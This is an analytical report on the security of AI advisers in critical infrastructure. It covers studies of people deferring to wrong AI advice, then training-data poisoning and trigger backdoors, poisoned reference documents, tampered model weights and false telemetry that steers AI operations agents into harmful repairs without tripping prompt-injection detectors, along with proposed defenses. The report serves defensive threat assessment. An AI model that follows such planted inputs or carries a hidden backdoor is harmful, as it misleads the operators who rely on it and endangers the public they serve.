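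People also noticed problems with the advice without always acting on them. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed its advice 61 percent of the time. In the third, participants who got no feedback accepted false answers much less often than true ones during the first four conversations (48 percent against 81 percent), so they must have sensed that something was wrong in particular cases. Yet by the last conversation, those whose adviser had kept giving false answers were no more sceptical of it than others were of an adviser that had always been right.

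Participants also could not tell a mistake from a deliberate deception. In the first experiment, they rated the likelihood that the never-right adviser had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. An operator who cannot tell the two apart might report a faulty product when they should call the security team.

People were less likely to be talked out of a correct answer when they were more confident in it. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a language model would talk 82 percent of people out of a correct answer they were 50 percent sure of, and 60 percent out of one they were 90 percent sure of. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, probability or logic were not.

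In the third experiment, participants who saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer switched 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those who had a conversation. If compromised, an adviser that argues for its answer may therefore be more dangerous than a display that shows only a recommendation.

The participants in these three experiments were undergraduates at one American university, and nobody paid them extra for correct answers. They may not have cared much whether they accepted a wrong answer about sourdough. Each also used the adviser for less than half an hour, while an operator might use one for years.

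### AI advisers against human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the AI advisers with people. They recruited adults online, paired some of them up, and gave one member of each pair the same job as the chatbot, which now ran on GPT-5. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65 percent when it was a person.

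Those two figures mix right and wrong advice, and they include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the participant already believed. In the last conversation, people accepted wrong advice 63 percent of the time from the AI and 33 percent of the time from the human. People accepted the AI's last answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right, and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

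The experiment compared two kinds of adviser, and in both cases somebody else made the decision. It therefore does not show that an attacker would do better to compromise a model than a person, because an attacker who has compromised the operator does not need to persuade anyone. The result is more relevant to the choice between corrupting an AI adviser and corrupting a colleague who also advises the operator, but it does not show how hard or expensive either would be.

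Even for that narrower choice, the human advisers were weak competition. They were volunteers who had just learned which answer to defend, and about half the time it was not their own answer. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. When defending the right answer, they still made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, including that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A senior engineer with twenty years at the utility would presumably be more convincing.

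*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that separated the source of advice from its quality. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. If that holds more widely, the AI's advantage in the fourth experiment came mostly from its longer and better-informed arguments, and people would not follow bad advice simply because it came from an AI.

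### A security chatbot that turned bad

Whereas Jones and colleagues asked people to choose an answer, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, watched how people set up a computer. The 15 participants, none of them security professionals, were told they were testing a chatbot that would help them set up a laptop for working from home. Each had five tasks to complete on a real Windows system: choosing a password, setting up antivirus software, configuring the firewall, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the automatic screen lock.

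For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers imitated an attack through a software supplier by secretly switching to a version they had trained to give bad advice. The order of the tasks varied, so each task was among the last two for some participants.

Participants in the study by Lit and colleagues followed the bad advice in more than half of the 30 tasks, but the exact rate is unclear. Eight participants carried out all of the bad advice and four carried out some of it, which would make at least 20 tasks, or about 67 percent. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 tasks using the bad advice, which is 53 percent. The counts may differ because one leaves out tasks that participants thought they had failed to finish.

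Whether they believed it depended on the subject:

| Task | Bad advice | Participants who trusted it | Participants who distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Password | Choose something short and familiar | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Allow connections the laptop did not need | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 4 | 2 |

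People doubted the advice on screen locks and encryption because it clashed with common sense. They did not need to understand encryption to see that leaving customer data unprotected was risky. The advice to run more than one antivirus program was just as wrong, since the programs can interfere with one another, but it sounded plausible because two layers of defence seem better than one. The participants who rejected it already knew that a computer should run only one antivirus program.

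They also judged the chatbot by things that had little to do with the quality of its advice. Their trust went up when it correctly told them where to find a setting, even if changing that setting was a bad idea. One participant lost all trust in it after applying its firewall directions to the wrong program. Such judgments are a poor way to detect a compromise, because a corrupted adviser can still describe the menus accurately.

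Participants often followed the bad chatbot's advice even when they distrusted it. They gave it a distrustful rating on 17 of the 28 tasks that have a rating, but followed its advice on at least 16 of all 30 tasks. One explained, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". Another let the chatbot weaken the firewall, then said that a chatbot could not be trusted to help an ordinary person secure a computer. Several participants noticed that the later advice was worse, but none concluded that somebody had tampered with the chatbot.

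The instructions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and they had no internet access to check it, which made it easy to comply. No group did the tasks without a chatbot, so the study can't show how many people would have chosen a weak password anyway. The sample was also very small, at 15 people. If the true count is 16 out of 30, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent, and the range should be somewhat wider because each person contributed two tasks.

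Programmers face a similar decision whenever a coding assistant suggests code. Ibrahim and colleagues give an example of overreliance in which a programmer accepts code with a security flaw despite knowing enough to have acted differently. Such code can pass every test the programmer runs, so there may be no sign that the advice was bad. Jones and colleagues' participants failed to learn from an adviser's record in much the same situation. A fair test of a poisoned coding assistant would also need a group working without an assistant, since programmers write insecure code on their own.

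### When seeing the AI's answer helps

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did include people working alone. They were studying *complementarity*, the hope that a person and an AI together will outperform either one alone, and wanted to know whether people could correct an AI where it was weakest. They used the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was least confident. Some participants answered unaided, while others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

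| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy after seeing the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the model was right, people clearly did better after seeing the answers. When it was wrong, they did slightly better, but that improvement could have been chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a slight ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

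The 61 percent figure probably overstates how often people followed wrong advice. Those who adopted a suggestion on these questions were correct 22 percent of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes right. If so, the share who adopted a wrong answer was nearer 48 percent. The questions were also very hard. People working alone got 81 percent of them wrong, so most people who got a question wrong by following the model would probably have gotten it wrong anyway, and the high follow rate did little measurable harm here.

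An attacker would gain more from questions that people would otherwise have answered correctly. Xu and colleagues also found 15 of these among the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set. On each, both of the model's suggestions were wrong, and most unaided people answered correctly, but most people who saw the suggestions did not. Many were tedious puzzles that a careful person could have solved, and people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. On 18 questions, most people found the right answer even though both suggestions were wrong, often because one suggestion was nearly right and easy to correct.

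These participants were online workers without specialist training, but they could search the internet. The errors were the model's ordinary mistakes, and nobody had selected them to be believable.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether training and experience help people spot bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to establish the product's credibility, and deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

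| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those images without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy could reflect harder images. A rating can also be wrong without matching the AI's suggestion, so the error rate may overstate how often radiologists followed it.

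Other studies compare how people perform with wrong advice and without AI. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes earlier work in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below what they achieved without AI. Both suggest that wrong advice causes professionals to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

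Explanations have not reliably stopped people from following wrong AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and advice from a systematically biased AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

People can be more likely to follow wrong advice from an AI when it includes a citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35 percent of the time. This happened 65 percent of the time when the model's wrong answer came with a supporting citation and 8 percent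 of the time when it didn't.

Judging from the reported comparison, the researchers did not assign citations at random, so answers with citations may also have been more convincing for other reasons. Still, a gap that large is a concern for any adviser that cites a library of procedures, because a reference to an altered procedure looks the same as a reference to a sound one. An operator who skipped the check because of the reference would have no protection.

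### Applying the figures to a control room

None of these experiments took place in a control room. Raees and Papangelis found the same imbalance more broadly, with 20 of their 22 experiments using laypeople and 7 using a simulated AI. The medical trials are closer to grid operation because the participants were professionals doing familiar work, but a radiologist's task of reading one image differs from an operator's task of watching a whole network.

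The most obvious difference is that an operator who accepts a wrong answer could black out a city, while a student loses nothing. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer was worth more to them, which suggests that the student figures are too high for a control room. They also cite research in which people relied more on an AI as tasks grew more complex, particularly when they lacked expertise. Operators facing several alarms on a hot afternoon could therefore lose some of the extra caution that comes with higher stakes.

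Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments than it would be from a working product. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and the worst adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments was never right. An operator whose adviser is wrong once in a hundred recommendations gets much less practice at catching errors and has less reason to look for them. This seems more likely to raise the share of wrong advice that operators follow than to lower it, but the experiments can't show by how much.

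On the other hand, operators can usually check advice against gauges, by phoning the substation, and often by asking a colleague at the next desk. In the experiments, Lit and colleagues cut off the internet, and Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. The laboratory figures are therefore most relevant to recommendations that operators can't easily verify or don't have time to verify.

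A utility could measure how often its operators follow wrong advice by planting wrong recommendations in a training simulator and comparing the results with those of operators who work through the same scenarios without the AI. Wenskovitch and colleagues' simulated contingency analysis shows that a control-room task can be set up this way. The test would need many planted errors. If operators followed 3 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent, too wide a range to tell a cautious control room from a careless one.

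## Judging how hard an AI adviser is to corrupt

Wrong advice that an operator would follow helps an attacker only if the attacker can get the adviser to give it. How hard this is depends mainly on which of the adviser's inputs the attacker can reach. Almost anyone can post a comment on a website that a model developer later collects as training text, but editing the switching procedures in the fictional control room should take an insider or an intruder.

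### Five places where outside material gets in

| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Users it reaches | What a defender could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to get text into the material a developer collects | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Potentially everyone who uses the model or a product built on it | Very little from outside, because poisoned models can pass ordinary tests; the developer can screen the data and trace its sources |
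| Reference documents | Permission to add or edit a document the adviser looks up, or control of an outside source it consults | Until someone corrects or removes the document | Everyone whose question brings up that document | The document, its editing history and a record of what the adviser consulted |
| Stored memory | A conversation or document from which the adviser saves notes | Across sessions, until someone clears the notes | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | The saved notes, if someone links them to later advice |
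| Live readings and logs | A way to make the system record false data, which for a public website may only require using the site | As long as the adviser still consults the false data | The sites whose data the attacker falsified | Sources that disagree, or one source with an unusually large influence |
| Software supply | A way to alter a model, tool or update before customers install it | Until customers replace the altered component | Every customer who installs it | Records of where the component came from and who changed it |

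The entry points that reach the most people also give an attacker the least control over whom they reach. An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the text, train a model on it and sell the model to a worthwhile target, while one who edits a single utility's procedures knows who will read them. Attacking a software supplier can combine wide reach with more control, and Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised supplier can expose otherwise unrelated organizations.

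Stored memory is probably the easiest route of attack to overlook. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes malicious instructions that enter memory in one session and affect the next four, possibly over days or weeks and for several users. Standard monitoring treats each session separately, so it does not connect bad advice on Friday to the malicious document someone uploaded on Monday.

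### Planting a trigger in training data

Most experiments on poisoned training data try to plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that the model shows only when a particular *trigger* appears in its input. The model otherwise behaves normally, so a test that doesn't include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has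 learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data, about one six-hundredth of the share that earlier studies had assumed.

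This makes poisoning look much easier, but the backdoor made the models produce gibberish rather than bad advice. An operator would ignore gibberish, so the attacker could at most disable the adviser at a bad moment. Souly and colleagues also tested these models before *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They left open whether the backdoor would survive that stage and whether a more complicated behavior would require more poisoned documents.

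A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior and followed it through post-training. They trained three models from scratch on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run one fixed command that would fetch and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if it produced the command at least once.

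| Model size (parameters) | Success when the trigger was ordinary wording | Success when the trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary wording was the kind that the victim's own requests might contain, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after the agent was deployed. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on standard tests, and the poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger.

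Success over 32 tries is a fair measure for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day, but it overstates the risk from any single request. The main experiment also used a lot of poison. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in the earlier study, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of requests. They tested this smaller amount in a single training run with the rare trigger, and not with the ordinary wording. Harmful actions seem to take more poison than gibberish, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and measures of success.

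The rise with model size is the more worrying result because commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect these models to be at least as vulnerable but lacked the resources to test them. They also planted only one fixed command. Someone attacking the fictional control room would want a switching plan that fits the state of the grid at the time, and Hu and colleagues did not show that a backdoor could produce such a plan.

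An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in the comment sections of public web pages would get through. They used stored copies of pages to avoid poisoning real data. Only 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages had a detectable comment section. Most comments on those pages survived conversion to plain text, but developers' filters for low-quality pages discarded nearly all of those. Overall, about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed. Graf and colleagues estimated that placing 250 documents would require posting on between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The estimate depends on one openly published set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.

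### Steering advice without a trigger

Graf and colleagues also tested a behavior closer to what a corrupted adviser would do. They trained models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred that company in new questions. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the preference of their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) rose by 19.0 percentage points. After post-training on clean data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. With a hundredth as much poison, 2.3 points remained. Because the remaining increase hardly depended on the dose, it may be mostly noise.

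In these experiments, larger models lost more of the poison's effect during post-training, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more of it. This may be because a trigger is so rare that clean training never affects it, while a general preference shapes many of the answers that post-training changes. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, an attacker would find it easier to plant a hidden command than to make an adviser slightly wrong about everything.

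Medical misinformation is another case with no trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of the training data with false medical text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increased harmful responses to adversarial prompts by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the research team work, says the attack was simulated on the Pile, a widely used public dataset. The study does not show that an attacker could choose which patient gets a harmful answer.

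Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful responses, and 81.3 percent of the responses it flagged were harmful. A grid operator would find such a screen harder to build, because drug interactions rarely change from day to day, while whether it is safe to close a breaker depends on what else is switched in at the time.

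The finding that the number of documents matters more than their share does not apply to every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupt. They found that the loss roughly follows

loss = *C* × (share of poisoned data)^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model generally worse therefore has to keep up with the size of the dataset, while one who wants to plant a trigger may not.

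### Changing what the adviser looks up

A vendor may train a model once and use it for a year, but the adviser consults its documents every day. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* judges that for systems that retrieve documents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. This is an expert judgment, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the effort each attack takes. One experiment needed hundreds of training documents to make a model produce gibberish, whereas *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack on reference libraries that uses a single false document for each question whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt.

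*ToxicRAG* tested 100 questions from each dataset on four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) with a simple search system. It added the false documents directly to the library, so the experiment shows what happens once a document is in place, not how hard it would be to get one into a utility's library. If the adviser reads a public wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki could add a false document, but a procedure library that needs two signatures for every change would be much harder to corrupt.

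Defenses for reference documents are also harder to judge than they appear. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds with and without the defense. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions under both conditions and found that defenses blocked some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before. If a defense reduces an attack's successes from 60 of 100 questions to 20, it might have fixed 40 answers, or fixed 50 and spoiled 10 that were previously safe. The difference would matter to a utility if one of those 10 concerned a hospital's power supply.

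### Tampering with the model itself

An attacker who can alter a finished model doesn't need to influence its training data. In a 2024 experiment, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1 percent of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. When tested on 1,025 false facts, the model repeated them while doing as well as before on other medical tasks. This is closer to steering real advice than any of the trigger experiments, because the model gives a specific wrong answer to an ordinary question. But the attacker needs a copy of the model and a way to get a customer to install the altered version.

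In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a realistic concern for hospitals. Privacy rules often lead hospitals to run openly available models on their own machines, and anyone can modify such a model and publish the result. They recommend that vendors document where a model came from and every change made since, and that hospitals test it for backdoors before use. They also recommend testing its reasoning on long, realistic cases, because they expect a poisoned model to struggle to stay coherent. That might expose a model that has learned false facts, but a model that misbehaves only after a trigger would reason normally throughout the test.

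### False telemetry

*Telemetry* is the logs, measurements and activity records a computer system produces about itself. Companies have begun to use AI to read telemetry, diagnose failures and recommend or carry out repairs. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use false telemetry to make the AI choose a harmful repair. Schneier drew wider attention to the work in August 2025 with *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*.

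The simulated attacker had no login and no inside knowledge. It could only use the public side of a website, but websites record some of what visitors send, including in error messages. The attacker used these records to plant a false explanation of a fault, along with a suggested repair that would weaken security, such as going back to an old program version with known flaws.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), with two AI agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90 percent of the 180 trials. The rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82 percent, because the only records an outsider could influence there garbled the false text.

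Ordinary prompt injections failed every time, even though the researchers tried them on one of the easiest combinations to attack. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognized that someone was trying to manipulate it. The successful attack supplied a plausible diagnosis rather than orders, and the agent then picked the harmful repair while trying to do its job. Three commercial and academic tools for detecting prompt injection consistently failed to catch this attack.

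The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the software on the server. These details might reassure an engineer who has to approve the repair, just as correct menu directions reassured the participants in Lit and colleagues' laptop study. But Pasquini and colleagues did not include any engineers, so their 90 percent measures how often the AI chose the harmful repair, not how often a person would approve it.

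The figure may also be out of date. The attack worked in 96 percent of trials with the older model, GPT-4o, and 84 percent with GPT-4.1, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and 84 percent is still very high. A reader of Schneier's blog also objected that commercial products usually clean up telemetry before using it, which might remove the false text. The experiment used a research platform, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

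Before the AI reads the application's records, the proposed defense, AIOpsShield, replaces any text that outsiders can influence with a neutral label, such as "User 12". To find where such text can appear, the defender sends harmless marker text through every public part of the application before the system goes into use and notes where it turns up in the records. Engineers can still read the original records. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the defense in place, none succeeded, and the agents diagnosed real faults about as well as before.

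Those were the same attacks as before, so the result doesn't show how well the defense would hold up against someone who had studied it. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defense would miss any place the defender had failed to map, and that it offers no protection against a tampered tool or a poisoned document. It also depends on engineers usually being able to diagnose computer faults without knowing what a visitor typed. But an adviser in a control room needs the line loads, and replacing a false load reading with a label would leave it without that number.

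Defenders need a different check for false readings. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes comparing several kinds of record and raising a warning when they disagree by more than a threshold, which the defender sets using data known to be clean. The paper notes that this check can fail because related sensors can agree and still be wrong. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for a single source that has too much influence, such as one customer account responsible for 90 percent of the reports that a tool has failed. In the control room, a sudden run of bad readings from one substation would deserve the same suspicion.

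### Comparison with staff and legacy controllers

None of these experiments tested attacks on staff or legacy controllers, so they can't show whether the AI adviser, a member of staff or a controller is easiest to compromise. Their results can't be compared with each other either, since one counts documents, another counts successful tries and a third measures a shift in preference. Data on how many employees click on a fake email wouldn't settle the question, because a click doesn't by itself give an attacker control over a breaker. A fair comparison would give attackers the same goal and budget against one organization, and record how often they succeeded by each route.

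Most of what is known about the other two targets is qualitative. Thapa and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure have traditionally relied on *segmented networks*, which keep control equipment apart from office computers and the internet. An attacker who wants to command a legacy controller directly must cross that gap. An adviser that reads maintenance tickets and vendor notices routinely brings outside text across it, so an attacker may be able to reach the adviser without breaking in. But a utility that must keep the power on has few chances to test and update old equipment, so a controller may be poorly defended against an attacker who does reach it.

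The difficulty of deceiving operators is changing too. Thapa and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to research their targets and write more convincing messages. If AI makes operators easier to deceive while also giving attackers an adviser to corrupt, attacking the adviser could become either more or less appealing relative to deceiving the operators.

The 0.5 chance of compromising the adviser in the earlier value comparison is therefore still a guess, and a utility would need a separate estimate for each entry point. The utility could start with the readings and reference documents, because its security team can feed false ones to a test copy of the adviser and count how often the advice changes. It cannot test the training data of a model it bought this way, so it would have to rely on what the vendor can document.

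## What earlier technologies show about attackers changing targets

AI advisers are too new to show whether attackers switch targets when the value of those targets changes, but airlines and banks have decades of records. Each industry made one kind of attack much harder at a known date, and researchers counted what attackers did afterward. The comparison with AI is imperfect because deference makes a new target more valuable instead of making an old one harder to attack, as a metal detector does. In the expected-gain formula, either change can lead an attacker to switch targets.

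### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied what terrorists did next, using quarterly counts of international attacks from 1968 to 1988. Enders and Sandler predicted the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of all types, then estimated how much each number changed when a new policy began. This let them see whether a fall in one type came with a rise in another.

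Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the main estimates:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter after metal detectors |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-takings | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

Before 1973 there were just over 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide, so by this estimate the detectors stopped most of them. But the two increases total about 19 attacks, more than the detectors prevented. Sandler describes a similar pattern at American embassies. After the United States fortified them in 1976, attacks on diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the compounds increased.

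The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. An earlier study by Enders, Sandler and a colleague put the fall in hijackings at almost 11 a quarter instead of 14. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, so the detectors may not have caused the whole fall.

A 2006 review of five studies of airport security, summarized in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database, found that tighter security led on average to about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The total number of attacks showed no statistically significant change. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are far from independent tests. Still, they suggest that many of the groups that gave up hijacking switched to other kinds of attack.

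### Chip cards and online fraud

The chip in a payment card creates a new code for every purchase, which makes a copied card nearly useless at a shop that reads chips. The chip doesn't protect online purchases, where the buyer types in the card number. If fraudsters change targets, online fraud should rise when chip cards are introduced.

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, reports that the rate of fraud in remote purchases rose significantly in many countries during the 2000s, immediately after they adopted chip cards. Markiewicz and Sullivan (2017), in *Managing Fraud in Remote Payments*, found that French fraud shifted from in-person to remote purchases between 2006 and 2015, and that Britain, Australia and Canada had similar shifts.

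In Britain, card fraud has shifted from counterfeit cards to remote purchases. According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, losses to counterfeit cards have fallen by 95 percent in 20 years, but criminals stole £215 million through remote purchases in the first half of 2025. Banks now protect many of these purchases with one-time passcodes, so criminals trick customers into revealing them.

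The United States began adopting chips later, in 2015, and saw no such surge. Hayashi calculates that remote fraud on the debit networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover rose by 2.6 cents per $100 spent between 2013 and 2015, from 14.3 cents to 16.9 cents. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years.

Hayashi suggests two reasons. American companies already had fairly good defenses against online fraud by 2015, and counterfeiting in shops still worked. In a companion briefing for the Kansas City Fed, she found that counterfeit fraud on the same three networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but had risen to 9.1 cents by 2021. In Australia and France the figure was about 0.1 cents. American terminals could still read a card's magnetic stripe when the chip failed, so fraudsters had less reason to move online.

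Both reasons fit target substitution, but Hayashi offered them after seeing the results. Because target substitution can explain both a surge and the lack of one, the results are only weak evidence for it.

According to an article in American Banker, online fraud grew because of online shopping and data breaches, and chips had little to do with it. Growth in shopping can't explain the surges Hayashi describes, because those are in fraud rates, which already account for higher spending. It probably does explain much of the growth in the total stolen. Remote debit spending on the three American networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. The fraud rate rose slightly over the same period, so the amount stolen must have grown at least fivefold.

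That growth resembles the claim about deference more closely than the chip does, because the target became more valuable and attacks kept pace. It is still weak evidence that anyone changed targets, since more online purchases also give existing online fraudsters more to steal.

### When crime doesn't move

Criminologists call a move of this kind *displacement*, and they have found that it is far from automatic. Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review started with more than 200 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as better locks or lighting. In 102 of them, the researchers had checked whether crime moved elsewhere. Some had also checked for the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, where crime falls even among targets that nobody protected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the results for 572 such checks:

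| What might change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, the benefits spread about as often as the crime moved. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller accounting, crime that moved elsewhere usually offset only part of the gain.

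Displacement and diffusion tied overall largely because of checks of nearby places, which make up almost half the total. A burglar may avoid a whole neighborhood because one street has new cameras, but nothing closely comparable happens when an attacker chooses between a password and an AI adviser. In checks for changes of target, method or type of crime, displacement was more common than diffusion, though it still appeared in only about a quarter of them.

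Displacement may also be more common than these figures reflect. The center notes that offenders can move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that victims rarely report, where researchers wouldn't see them. Two reviewers coded each check by whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a loose standard. The center recommends treating the percentages as a general guide.

The center's account of which offenders change targets helps reconcile the review with the hijackings and the card fraud. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely than casual offenders to look for a new target, and they tend to choose one close to what they already know. A shoplifter who finds the local supermarket better guarded will probably not travel across town, whereas a terrorist group that can no longer hijack planes still has its cause, weapons and experience of taking hostages.

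Anyone trying to black out a city is likely to be highly motivated, and so more likely to change targets. Familiarity with current methods makes a change less likely, at least at first. A group that has spent ten years stealing passwords has the skills and tools to steal more, but would need new ones to corrupt an adviser.

### Why many possible attacks never occur

An attack can be possible, and even profitable against some victims, without anyone attempting it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite their poor security habits. For example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so a thief who learned dogs' names could get into some accounts. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those few accounts are worth. An attacker who targets many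 people needs to profit on average across all attempts, including those that fail.

Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* adds to this argument that attackers also have to find suitable victims and turn access into money. Stolen bank passwords are cheap because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves need helpers, known as money mules, to receive the money and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse, and the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does.

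The cost of finding victims depends on how rare they are. An attacker usually has to judge from outward signs, such as a person's address or job. For rare victims, Herley shows that a useful sign must satisfy approximately:

how many times more common the sign is among good targets than bad ones ≥ success rate the attacker needs ÷ share of targets that are good

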